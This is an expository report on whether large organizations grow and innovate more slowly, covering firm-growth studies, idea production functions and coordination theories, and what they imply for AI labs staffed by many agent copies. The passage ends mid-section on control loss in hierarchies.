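# Why large organizations' growth slows with size, and what that predicts for automated AI research labs

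## The question and the terms it uses

Economists have studied the link between a company's size and its growth since the 1930s. Many managers and economists believe that large organizations slow down, meaning that they grow by smaller percentages than small ones and get less out of each person they add. This now matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI models have started to hand parts of their research to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An automated lab is an AI developer in which agents do most of the research and engineering. Because a company can run as many copies of an agent as its computing power allows, such a lab could go from thousands of researchers to hundreds of thousands without hiring anyone. Whether it would then slow down depends on why large organizations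 do, if they do.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare an imagined future lab that has a workforce of 4,000 with an automated version that has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human in the field and fifty times as fast. Both labs have the same computing power. Fifty times the workers at fifty times the speed comes to 2,500 times the labor, yet Greenblatt's best guess is that the automated lab would improve its algorithms only about twenty times as fast. Much of this gap comes from a judgment about how far crowding and limited computing power would hold the extra workers back. Real labs are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization, where people still set the priorities.

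### Three meanings of "slowing"

The claim that large organizations slow down can mean three different things, and people often use evidence for one as if it settled another.

"Growth slows with size" can mean that large firms grow by a smaller percentage than small ones. Suppose a company of 100 people grows to 130 in a year, and a company of 50,000 grows to 52,500. The small company grew by 30% and the large one by 5%, although the large one added more than eighty times as many people. Slower percentage growth doesn't imply that anyone in the firm produces less. A company may grow slowly because it has already sold to most of its possible customers, while its engineers are as productive as ever.

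"Slowing" can also mean that each added researcher adds less. If 100 researchers find 100 improvements a year, and 200 researchers starting from the same state of knowledge would find 162, then the second hundred add only 62, and the average falls from 1 improvement per person to 0.81. This is a claim about the pace of research at one moment, and the larger lab is still faster than the smaller one.

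Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research scales differently from manufacturing. A firm that doubles all its workers, machines and land can at least do the same thing twice and get twice the goods. But a research group that does the same thing twice gets an almost worthless second copy of a blueprint it already has. Adding researchers therefore speeds up progress only as far as the group can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

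The remaining meaning is that steady progress needs ever more researchers. In the standard example, computer chips, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of their study as in the early 1970s. This claim is about the pace of research over time, so even a lab whose staff never changed would slow down as it used up the easier discoveries. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI of gains that a lab can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

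### Size, growth and elasticity

Studies of firms measure size by employees or sales, and studies of research usually count research staff or research spending. These measures tend to move together in an ordinary company, but they may not in an automated lab. Such a lab could double its sales and multiply its research labor by ten without adding employees, so its growth rate would depend heavily on the measure used. Counting agents helps, but the amount of work one agent does can vary. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 adds up running time, and an hour of an agent's running time may be worth more or less than an hour of a researcher's.

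A growth rate is the change in size over a period divided by the size at the start, so sales that go from $200 million to $230 million in a year have grown by 15%. The usual benchmark for growth rates is Gibrat's law, which Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. It holds that a firm's expected growth rate, and the spread around it, do not depend on its size. If firms with 100 employees grow by 10% on average, and one in five of them shrinks, the same should be true of firms with 10,000. Each large firm would still add a hundred times as many people on average. The claim that growth slows with size contradicts Gibrat's law, because it means that larger firms have lower expected growth rates. Economists have tested the law many times, but their samples and methods vary so much that the results are hard to compare.

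The central measure for research is an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. If the elasticity of progress to researchers is 0.7, then 1% more researchers make progress 0.7% faster. Whether other inputs are fixed matters a great deal in an AI lab, because doubling the researchers without adding chips will normally speed up progress less than doubling both.

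### The idea production function

Growth economists put the claims about research into one equation, the idea production function. Charles Jones introduced this form of it in 1995 for whole economies, and others have since applied it to single technologies. With *A* for the level of technology and *L* for research labor, it reads:

growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation with a constant in front, which we can omit here by choosing suitable units. Other writers multiply both sides by *A*, which makes the left side the absolute improvement and the last term *A*^(1−β) without changing what the equation means. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take *A* to be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capabilities with half the training compute.

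The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress to the number of researchers working at the same time, or the returns to parallel effort. To see its effect, replace *L* by 2*L* and leave *A* alone, since the technology has had no time to change:

(2*L*)^λ × *A*^(−β) = 2^λ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The pace doubles if λ = 1 and rises by 62% if λ = 0.7, as in the example of the 200 researchers. The difference grows with larger increases. Going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 multiplies the pace by 50 if λ = 1, but by only about 15.5 if λ = 0.7.

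| λ | Pace of progress with twice the researchers | Pace with fifty times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 15.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 7.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 3.2 times |

The exponent β measures the rising difficulty of ideas, meaning how strongly past discoveries slow further ones. Each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.

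Technology keeps growing at a constant rate only if λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. If β is above zero, the number of researchers must therefore rise forever. Bloom and colleagues estimate that chip density grew at a steady 35% or so a year while output per researcher fell by about 6.8% a year. Research effort must have risen by about 6.8% a year to make up for that fall, so the ratio of λ to β is roughly 5 (35 divided by 6.8).

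Such a history can be used to estimate only that ratio. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.19 fits the chip figures, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.10. But if the industry had doubled its researchers overnight, progress would have been twice as fast with the first pair and 41% faster with the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies the same equation to AI researchers, also notes how hard it is to separate λ from the effect of technology becoming harder to improve. An automated lab would be close to the overnight case, so a forecast for it requires a separate estimate of λ.

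The measurements are unreliable even before anyone tries to separate the two. Erdil and colleagues note that researchers often do not know which inputs to count. For example, a study of software progress that counts people may leave out the growing computing power those people had for experiments. They also report that in many data sets, no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Flawed data are a more plausible explanation for this than research effort really having no effect.

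The equation also omits several things that matter at the scale of an automated lab. It uses the same λ for labs of every size. Greenblatt and Lifland instead suppose an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With those exponents, the fiftyfold expansion gives a speedup of a little over three times, about the same as the earlier fivefold one. Trammell objects more fundamentally that with any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers can produce any speed. No number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, probably in several rounds. Trammell infers that there is a limit at any moment to how much research effort a lab can use, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise it.

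Tadepalli objects to treating research labor, *L*, as a single quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If research is divided this way, a very large number of agents may speed up their own tasks, but the lab would still have to wait for people to finish theirs.

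### The candidate brakes

In this report, a brake is any cause that makes an organization's growth or output per worker fall as it gets larger. Possible brakes come from several research literatures, and they do not all explain the same kind of slowing.

- Measurement artefacts and age can make large firms look slow when size is not the reason. A small firm is often one that has just had a bad year and will recover, and a young firm may grow fast because it is young.
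- Hiring and training take time, including the time of the experienced staff who do the interviewing and teaching.
- Communication takes up more of the day as more people need to know what the others are doing. It is a large part of coordination cost, the time and effort that go into dividing work, sharing information, and checking and combining results.
- Managers' attention is limited. One manager can direct only so many people (the span of control), so a larger firm needs more managers, and then managers for the managers.
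- Incentives conflict when people work for their own promotion, budget or credit at the organization's expense.
- Work gets duplicated when two teams look for the same improvement and both find it.
- Ideas become harder to find as a field advances. The age of the field is the cause here, but an organization usually gets larger over the same years.
- Compute may be scarce. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if their number grows faster than the supply of chips, each of them can run fewer experiments.
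- Some steps must happen in sequence. A team that needs the result of one training run to design the next has to wait for it, however many colleagues are free.
- Human review may hold up the rest of the lab if people must still check results and decide what to pursue.
- Money and demand can run out: customers may not want more of the product, or investors may not pay for more growth.

Limited money and demand mainly slow a firm's growth, while duplicated work and sequential steps slow research. Scarce managerial attention could slow both.

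### What each kind of evidence can show

Company records cover many real firms, but nobody assigned those firms their size. Large firms also tend to be old and to sell in mature markets, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The records measure growth in firm size, so drawing conclusions about research from them requires a further argument. Research records are more relevant because they compare researchers or spending with discoveries. But as in the chip example, crowding and harder ideas have much the same effect on the data over decades.

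Theories of organization describe mechanisms, which we need to judge whether something that slows people would also slow software. But these theories rarely estimate the size of the effect. Experiments can, because the experimenter chooses the team's size and holds the task fixed, although human teams in experiments are small and work for short periods. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. This test would measure λ with little interference from β, but it requires a problem with a clear score, which much of a lab's work lacks.

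Data from AI labs cover the organizations in question, but the labs choose what to publish, and several things change at once. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but adds that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. Nobody can observe a lab with 200,000 automated researchers, so forecasts for that scale come only from economic models and depend heavily on the values the modeler chooses for λ and β.

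## Company records: growth by size and age

Statistical offices have followed millions of ordinary firms for decades, and researchers can use their records to test whether firms grow by smaller percentages because they are large. The records measure growth in a firm's size, not the pace of its research.

### Tests of Gibrat's law

Early tests gave Gibrat's law some support. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini found that it held for the 500 largest industrial corporations in the United States. Edwin Mansfield got more mixed results in 1962 when he studied almost every firm in the American steel, oil refining and tire industries, over periods of roughly a decade between 1916 and 1957. The law failed in seven of ten cases when he counted firms that disappeared as having shrunk by 100%, and in four when he counted only the survivors.

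The studies of the 1980s had larger samples and mostly contradicted the law. David Evans published two of them in 1987. The first covered about 20,000 US manufacturing firms from 1976 to 1982, and the second covered 42,339 firms in 100 manufacturing industries from 1976 to 1980. In both, Evans related employment growth to size and age together, corrected for firms that had closed, and found that growth fell with size. In the second study, growth fell with size in 89% of the industries and with age in 76%. The departures from the law were largest among small firms.

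*The Relationship Between Firm Size and Firm Growth in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Hall, 1986) covers only companies listed on the stock market, about 1,800 of them in 1976. The law failed weakly for the smaller companies and held for the larger ones. Even the smaller companies were big enough to have sold shares to the public. Magda Bianco and Paolo Sestito found a much lower boundary in their study of Italian firms from 1985 to 1990, where they could accept the law for all firms with more than 45 employees.

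For listed firms, any link between size and average growth is very weak. *Scaling behavior in economics* (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1996) plotted the yearly growth of all listed US manufacturers from 1974 to 1993 against the logarithm of their size. The slope was below 0.01 in absolute value, positive in some years and negative in others. Even with a slope of 0.01, the growth rates of two firms would differ by only about 2.3 percentage points if one were ten times as large as the other.

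*Defending Gibrat's Law as a Long-Run Regularity* (Lotti, Santarelli and Vivarelli, 2007) offers a way to reconcile the early and later results. The study followed a population of firms over time and found that the law failed at first because smaller firms grew faster. As weaker firms dropped out and the others learned their business, the survivors' growth came much closer to the law. The law would therefore hold in a sample of long-established corporations like Simon and Bonini's, but not in one full of recent entrants.

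*Gibrat's Law*, by Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, reviews about 60 tests and concludes that the law is neither generally valid nor systematically wrong, and that it holds best among the largest firms and in some service industries. Some of the disagreement among the tests comes from two statistical problems that can make small firms appear to grow faster when size has no effect.

### Two sources of a false size effect

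Suppose two firms both have a true size of 100 and neither is growing. In the first year, a recording error or an unusual season puts one in the records at 90 and the other at 110. In the second year, the records show both at 100. The first firm appears to have grown by 11.1% and the second to have shrunk by 9.1%. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, an economist who sorts firms by their first-year size will conclude that small firms grow faster.

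Sorting by second-year size produces the opposite error. For example, two more firms of true size 100 might both be recorded at 100 in the first year, then at 90 and 110 in the second. In these records, the firm that ends up smaller has shrunk by 10% and the one that ends up larger has grown by 10%.

In the 1990s Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and Scott Schuh proposed a compromise in which each firm is sorted by the average of its two sizes and its change is divided by that average. In the example, the firm that went from 90 to 100 and the firm that went from 100 to 90 both have an average size of 95, with growth rates of +10.5% and −10.5%. The other two have an average size of 105, with growth rates of −9.5% and +9.5%. Average growth in each size class is now zero, which is correct.

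The compromise works because the changes in the example are temporary. If changes are permanent, averaging creates a different error. If one firm grows permanently from size 100 to 120 and another shrinks permanently from 100 to 80, their average sizes are 110 and 90. Measured against those averages, the firm in the larger class grew by 18% and the firm in the smaller class shrank by 22%. Size appears to help growth, although both firms started out equal. This matters for large companies because Hall found that most yearly changes in employment at listed manufacturers were permanent and that measurement error played almost no role. For companies like these, sorting by first-year size is probably the better method.

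Small firms can also appear to grow faster than large ones if more of them close after a bad year and a study counts only survivors. Suppose there are 100 small firms and 100 large ones. In each group, half the firms have a good year and grow by 20%, and half have a bad year that would shrink them by 20%, so expected growth is zero in both groups. But 30 of the small firms with a bad year have no reserves and close, while every large firm survives. The 70 remaining small firms, 50 that grew and 20 that shrank, average 8.6% growth because the 30 that closed are no longer counted. The large firms still average zero because none of their bad results were removed.

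The small firms' 8.6% growth rate covers only those that survived. Counting each closure as a loss of 100% lowers the average to −24% for all the small firms that started.

In real data, the result also depends on whether closures are counted. Zoltan Acs and David Audretsch used the same database as Evans but counted closures as losses, and found no significant difference in growth between size classes in 60% of 408 US manufacturing industries. In Spain, José Fariñas and Lourdes Moreno followed 1,971 manufacturers from 1990 to 1995. Larger firms failed less often, but larger survivors grew more slowly, and these differences cancelled out, leaving no significant link between size and expected growth.

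However, closures do not explain every departure from the law. Evans corrected for them and still found that growth fell with size. Hall also corrected for companies leaving the sample. Because many had been taken over rather than gone bankrupt, Hall estimated each company's chance of leaving mainly from its stock market value relative to its assets. This correction moved the results further from the law, which now failed weakly for companies of all sizes.

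### Size or age

Most small firms are also young, so a size effect may really be an age effect. To separate them, researchers need to know when each firm started, and the older databases recorded this poorly or not at all.

*Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010) uses US Census records from 1976 to 2005 that cover every private non-farm business with at least one paid employee. It analyzes growth from 1992 onward, because that is the first year in which every firm up to 15 years old can be given an exact age. The resulting data set has more than 70 million observations, each covering one firm in one year. The records link every workplace to its owner, so the researchers could remove the effect of takeovers. Opening a new branch therefore counts as growth, but buying a factory with 500 workers and keeping all 500 does not.

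They first sorted firms by size at the start of the year, except new firms, which they sorted by size at the end of the year. Employment in firms with one to four workers grew 15.2 percentage points a year faster than in firms with 500 or more. The advantage shrank quickly with size, to 3.3 points for firms with five to nine workers and 1.7 points for those with 10 to 19. When they sorted by average size instead, small firms still grew faster, but by much less.

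They then controlled for age by calculating each size class's growth within nine age groups and averaging the results as if every size class had the same mix of ages. The advantage of small firms disappeared. When firms were classified by starting size, those with five to 499 workers grew more slowly than the largest class. When they were classified by average size, growth rose steadily with size up to 500 workers.

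| Firms included | Sorted by | Ignoring age | Controlling for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including new and closing firms | Starting size | Small firms grow much faster | No consistent pattern |
| All, including new and closing firms | Average size | Small firms grow slightly faster | Large firms grow faster |
| Only firms that continue | Starting size | Small firms grow faster | Small firms grow faster |
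| Only firms that continue | Average size | Large firms grow faster | Large firms grow faster |

New firms account for most of the change in the upper half of the table. Nearly all of them are small, and a firm in its first year has the highest growth rate possible because it has grown from nothing. A size class that contains nearly all the new firms will therefore seem to grow fast even if its other firms are shrinking. In 2005, new firms added about 3.5 million jobs, while the private sector as a whole gained only 2.5 million.

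After the first year, young firms tend to grow quickly or close. Among firms that survived, those under five years old grew fastest, whatever their size. But within five years, closures eliminated between 40% and 47% of the jobs that a typical group of new firms had created. Haltiwanger and colleagues found this pattern in every broad sector they examined, from services to durable goods manufacturing.

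The lower half of the table is less settled. Among firms that continue, controlling for age makes little difference, and whether smaller firms grow faster depends on how the researcher sorts firms by size. Evans's result for survivors agrees with the row for starting size. The right choice of row depends on how much of a firm's yearly change in size is temporary. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that growth reversed especially strongly in small firms, so regression to the mean probably explains much of the apparent advantage of the smallest survivors. For large companies, Hall's evidence suggests that the changes are permanent, which favors the row for starting size.

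Most forecasts about AI assume that the lab survives, so the relevant comparison is among continuing firms, particularly large ones. The Census study can't be used for this comparison because its top size class puts a company with 600 workers together with one that has 600,000.

### Why older firms might grow more slowly

Young firms grow faster partly because they have room to catch up. A new company may take years to find customers and earn lenders' trust, and it grows as it does so. This would also apply to an AI company, whether people or AI did its research.

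In *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?*, Crouzet, He and colleagues (2025) propose a cause inside the organization. In their model, a firm writes a rule whenever it solves a new kind of problem, so that it need not solve the same problem twice. When a new line of business appears, in which people work in a different style, its managers want to solve some problems in ways that break the old rules. They have to justify each exception in committees, which takes longer as the list of rules grows.

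The share of time that a manager in the new business has left for productive work is

1 − γ × |Δ|

where |Δ| is the difference in style between the new business and the old one, which sets how often they disagree, and γ is the time that disagreements take up, which rises with the number of rules. If |Δ| is 0.2, a young firm with a γ of 0.1 loses 2% of its managers' time, and an old firm with a γ of 0.6 loses 12%. If the new business suits the old style, |Δ| is zero and the old firm loses nothing, however many rules it has.

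To test this, Crouzet and colleagues measured style with a US government database that scores each occupation on 16 characteristics, such as attention to detail, adaptability and independence. They used the text of new patents to predict which occupations would grow or shrink in each industry, and therefore how far the industry's average style would move over the next five years. In their standard example, better engines fitted the habits of the old car makers, but software required engineers who put flexibility ahead of preventing errors.

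Their main sample contains listed US companies between 2003 and 2019. If the predicted change in style was one standard deviation greater, a company's sales growth over the next five years changed by

0.052 − 0.020 × ln(age)

This is a gain of about 2.0 percentage points for a five-year-old company and a loss of about 2.6 points for a 50-year-old one. Results for employment were similar. In the Census data, which cover a much broader population of firms, the same change in style was associated with 3.5 points more employment growth for firms aged one to five, but only 1.1 points more for those aged 16 to 20. The number of new patents in an industry had no such effect, so old firms seem to struggle with changes of style rather than with new technology itself.

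These effects are modest compared with the total growth gap between young and old companies. At an average level of style change, the same estimates imply that a 50-year-old company's sales grow about 25 percentage points less over five years than a five-year-old company's. An extra standard deviation of style change widens that gap by less than five points, so most of the age effect must come from something else, such as a maturing market or forms of rigidity that this measure misses. The evidence on rules is also indirect. Employees of older companies mention rules and wasteful meetings more often in online reviews, but the study does not show that the companies with the most rules fall behind.

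In the same estimates, age predicts slower growth among listed companies but size does not, which helps with the unsettled question about large survivors. With age held constant, doubling a company's sales raised its later sales growth by about 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Size also made no difference to how well companies coped with a change in style.

If accumulated rules do slow old firms, they would probably slow an automated lab less. Agents could read a long rulebook in minutes, and the lab could change how they work by changing their instructions, without hiring a different kind of engineer. But the rules would still slow work wherever people had to approve each exception.

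### The largest companies

Averages over all firms may not describe the largest ones. In *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) traced the origins of the largest US companies in 1917, 1955 and 2018. Among the largest manufacturing and mining companies, the median age was 30 in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. In all three years, an unusually large number dated from 1880 to 1920, when mass production was spreading. They attribute this to a technology that rewarded large scale and to what its early adopters learned by using it.

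Even so, only 21% of the 388 largest industrial companies in 1955 were still on the 2018 list under their own control, and another 21% had become part of companies on it. The 2018 list included 137 companies from the 1880–1920 generation, of which only 50 had been among the top 388 in 1955. The rest, such as Nucor and Harley-Davidson, rose into the top group when they were at least 35 years old, so age does not rule out fast growth. Large service companies, including software firms, were much younger, with a median age of 43 in 2018.

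The companies on such lists are the winners, so their histories don't show a newly large firm's odds of similar success. *The Origins of Top Firms* (Kochen and Guntin, 2025) partly addresses this by comparing winners with other survivors, using the growth histories of Spanish firms that had reached the age of 20. The top 1% by output had started about eight times as large as the rest. Over two decades they grew 10.6-fold, or about 12.5% a year, while the others grew 1.7-fold, or 2.7% a year. The top firms also began with twice as much capital per unit of output and made almost no profit in their early years.

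Starting large did not stop these firms from growing fast, but the comparison selects firms by their size at age 20. Even if Gibrat's law held exactly, the largest firms at that age would tend to be those that had started large and then had good luck. The Spanish figures are therefore compatible with the law and do not show that starting large makes a firm grow faster.

Large companies do less well in research on productivity. In *Idea Rents and Firm Growth*, Boppart, Klenow and colleagues (2025) infer that expected growth differs between companies, contrary to Gibrat's law, because investors pay much more per dollar of earnings for some companies than for others, and these differences last for years. They use a model based on this inference to estimate how much each company adds to economy-wide productivity growth. The smallest listed firms that together make 10% of sales contribute more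 than 10% of the growth, while the largest firms with the same share of sales contribute notably less than 10%. The 2026 version of the paper also finds that the largest companies contribute less than their share of sales.

*Innovative Growth Accounting* (Klenow and Li, 2020) reached a similar result using data on the plants that US businesses opened, expanded and closed between 1982 and 2013. Large established firms had a quarter of all employees but produced a tenth of productivity growth. Firms up to five years old produced almost half of that growth, three times their share of employment.

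These estimates concern improvements in productivity, which are closer to research output than headcount is. They do not measure what an added researcher contributes, however, because a company can also raise productivity by copying a better method or opening a better-run shop. Klenow and Li's figures also do not separate the effects of size and age, because a large established firm is both large and old.

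### The spread of growth rates

Under Gibrat's law, the spread of growth rates is also the same for firms of every size. This part of the law is clearly wrong, because large firms grow more steadily than small ones. The narrower spread leaves average growth unchanged, but how quickly it narrows with size gives some indication of how far the parts of a large organization succeed and fail together. That would matter a great deal in a lab staffed by copies of one model.

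Consider a firm made up of *N* units of equal size, such as divisions or product lines. The growth rate of each unit varies from year to year with variance σ², and the growth rates of any two units have a correlation of ρ. The firm's growth rate is the average of its units' growth rates. The variance of their sum has *N* terms of σ², one for each unit, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of units. To get the variance of the average, divide by *N*²:

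variance = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *N*

If the units are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/*N*. The standard deviation is then σ/√*N*, so it falls as size to the power −0.5, and a firm a hundred times as large has a tenth of the spread. If the units are perfectly correlated, ρ is 1 and the spread stays at σ regardless of size. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the spread falls towards a floor of σ√ρ as the number of units grows.

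The spread of growth rates falls with firm size much more slowly than it would if firms were made up of independent units. In Amaral and colleagues' sample of listed US manufacturers, the standard deviation of growth fell as sales to the power −0.20 (±0.03), or as the number of employees to the power −0.18. *Growth volatility and size* (Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2018) also found an average exponent of −0.18 in the official business registers of many countries. With an exponent of −0.2, a firm 100 times as large as another has about 40% of its spread, compared with 10% if the units were independent.

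The table compares these cases for a firm whose single units have a standard deviation of 40%.

| Number of units | Independent units (ρ = 0) | Correlated units (ρ = 0.1) | Size to the power −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 17.4% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 13.2% | 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 12.7% | 6.3% |

The oldest explanation for why the variance of growth rates declines only slowly with firm size is that a firm's units are correlated. Riccaboni, Pammolli and colleagues (2009) recount in *The Size Variance Relationship of Business Firm Growth Rates* that Simon and Mansfield argued in the 1960s that units under the same management make similar decisions and so rise and fall together. Stephen Hymer and Peter Pashigian replied that large firms were riskier than expected because of economies of scale and monopoly power.

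A fixed correlation between units, however, does not fit the exponent of −0.2. As the table shows, it produces a steep fall that then levels off, rather than a steady decline. To follow the −0.2 line, the correlation would have to drop from about 0.15 in a firm with 100 units to about 0.025 in a firm with 10,000. John Sutton, who named this the scaling puzzle, proposed a model of how firms divide into units that gives an exponent of −0.25. Wyart and Bouchaud regard this as not far from the measured value in *Statistical models for company growth* (2002).

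Another possible explanation is that a company's units differ in size. If a drug company sells 50 products but gets most of its revenue from one, its sales are about as unsteady as that product's. Riccaboni and colleagues showed that independent units can produce exponents between −0.14 and −0.2 if their sizes differ enough. But Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, tested models of this kind on listed US companies and found that they predict more very unstable firms than the data contain. Extreme growth rates also remained too common among the largest companies, where the fluctuations of many independent units should have evened out. They conclude that nobody yet understands the mechanism well.

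Recent French data change what a theory must explain. Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025), in *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, examined about 1.7 million yearly observations of French manufacturers from 2000 to 2019. They sorted these by sales into groups with equal numbers of observations and measured the spread of growth rates in each. Below about €350,000 in yearly sales, the spread fell with an exponent of about −0.5, as it would for independent units, but above that level it flattened out. The median firm in 2019 sold more than this, so growth seems to stop becoming more stable at a fairly small size. Moran and colleagues measured an exponent of about −0.2 over most of the size range of US companies, but they also found a slower decline among the very largest.

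If units have a small fixed correlation, the formula predicts that the spread falls steeply with size and then flattens. Fontanelli and colleagues explain this pattern with a different model, in which firms compete for risky business opportunities. Larger firms compete for more opportunities, and more productive firms are more likely to gain from them. If the largest firms were always the most productive, the spread would keep falling with size. In France, the correlation between size and productivity is only about 0.2, so many large firms are not especially productive and lose business about as readily as they win it. The spread fell more steeply in industries where size and productivity were more closely correlated, as the model predicts. This supports their explanation, but correlation between units could also contribute.

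In a lab staffed by copies of one AI model, ρ would probably be higher than in a firm with varied staff, because the copies would tend to misjudge the same problems. With a ρ of 0.5, ten units would reduce the spread to 74% of a single unit's, and no number of units could reduce it below 71%. A lab with 100,000 such agents would be hardly steadier than one with 100. The formula also gives a team's effective size, which is the number of independent workers it is equivalent to. Researchers have to measure ρ for the agents' errors directly, because the correlation between divisions' sales is a different quantity.

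### A young, large lab staffed by copies

The records give little reason to expect an AI company's growth to slow merely because the company has become large. Among listed firms, size has almost no link with later growth after accounting for age, and in the Census data the apparent advantage of small firms comes mostly from new firms and temporary fluctuations. If a large AI company's growth does slow, the cause is more likely to be its age, market or supply of capital than its size.

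This inference has a large gap because the data contain almost no firms that are both young and very large. Haltiwanger and colleagues describe young firms with more than 10,000 employees as "virtually non-existent", and had to merge their upper size classes for that reason. An AI lab that reached that size within ten years would fall outside the range in which anyone has tested the effect of age against the effect of size. Today's AI labs add only a few cases.

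The records would also miss much of an automated lab's growth, because the Census does not count AI agents as employees, and agents add to sales only if their work brings in revenue.

Even the lab's age would be hard to interpret. In Crouzet and colleagues' model, firms become rigid because they add rules as problems arise, and age matters only because problems take time to arise. Agents that worked fifty times as fast as people would run into new problems sooner. If the lab wrote a rule after each one, it could have as many rules as a 50-year-old company within a year or two. It could also delete rules more easily than a human organization can, if someone could tell which ones were still needed.

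## Theories of why large organizations slow down, applied to AI staff

Company records show little sign that size alone slows established firms, yet economists and engineers have proposed several reasons why it should. These can both be right, because managers reorganize when a structure stops working, and the records show only the slowdown that remains afterward. A lab staffed by copies of an AI model would have other ways to work around the same causes. Each theory includes some quantity that copying would change, and the size of that change determines how much of the slowdown would remain. Most of the theories concern a firm's size or its output of ordinary goods, so they apply to the pace of research only where research depends on the same mechanism.

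### Communication between workers

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that took about 5,000 person-years of work between 1963 and 1966. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks divides the cost of adding people to a project into training and communication. Training costs rise in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication costs rise faster if every worker has to coordinate with every other, because *n* workers form

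*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs. A lab of 4,000 people has about 8 million pairs, and a lab of 200,000 has about 20 billion. Fifty times the staff means about 2,500 times as many possible links.

The cost depends on how much time each pair needs. Suppose that each link takes up a share *c* of both partners' time. A worker with *n* − 1 partners has 1 − *c*(*n* − 1) of the week left, so the group does as much productive work as

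*n* × [1 − *c*(*n* − 1)]

undisturbed workers. If *c* is 0.1%, which is 2.4 minutes of a 40-hour week, this total peaks at about 500 workers, who together do the work of 250. With 1,001 workers, everyone talks all week and nobody produces anything.

Training can cancel the benefit of new staff even in a small group. In one of Brooks's examples, three programmers have four months for a job, but the work planned for the first month takes two. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The training uses three unplanned person-months, and the project is as late as if no one had joined. Brooks's general rule, which he admitted oversimplifies, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

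Large organizations avoid most of the possible communication links by arranging people in a tree. If each manager directs seven people, nobody has more than eight regular contacts, and *N* people need only *N* − 1 links. An organization with fifty times the staff then needs about fifty times the links. But a tree only roughly matches the network of people who need to talk to each other, which is why organizations add committees and task forces.

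Modular work reduces communication further. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers should know how their part connects to the others but not how the others work inside. Brooks considered this sound design but dangerous to depend on, because teams keep changing their parts. For example, one programmer may slow down a rarely used function while a colleague is building something that relies on its speed.

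Copying an AI model removes most of the need to train new staff, since a copy starts with everything the original had learned. It may also lower *c*, if agents exchange files faster than people hold meetings. Running the same number of agents faster doesn't help by itself, because an agent that works and communicates fifty times as fast still spends the same share of its time on communication. If *c* fell a hundredfold, the best size for a group in which everyone coordinates with everyone would rise from 500 to about 50,000. A lab with 200,000 agents would still need a hierarchy, modules or both.

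### Control lost between layers

A hierarchy saves links but sends instructions and reports through more hands. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that what gets lost on the way limits the size of firms. His model, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) restate in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, rests on the span of control, *s*, and on the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, α. With *N* workers at the bottom, there are ln *N* / ln *s* steps between them and the top, and each step multiplies the useful part of their work by α. Effective output is therefore proportional to

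*N* × α^(ln *N* / ln *s*) = *N*^(1 + ln α / ln *s*)

With a span of 7 and an α of 0.9, the exponent is about 0.95. A fiftyfold expansion adds two layers, which together preserve 81% of the intent, so output rises about 40-fold. With an α of 0.99, output rises 49-fold. A wider span also reduces the loss because it requires fewer layers.

| Share of intent each layer passes on (α) | Exponent, span of 7 | Output from fifty times the staff, span of 7 | Output from fifty times the staff, span of 50 |
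|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.70 | 15.6 times | 28 times |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 31.9 times | 40 times |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 40.5 times | 45 times |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 49.0 times | 49.5 times |

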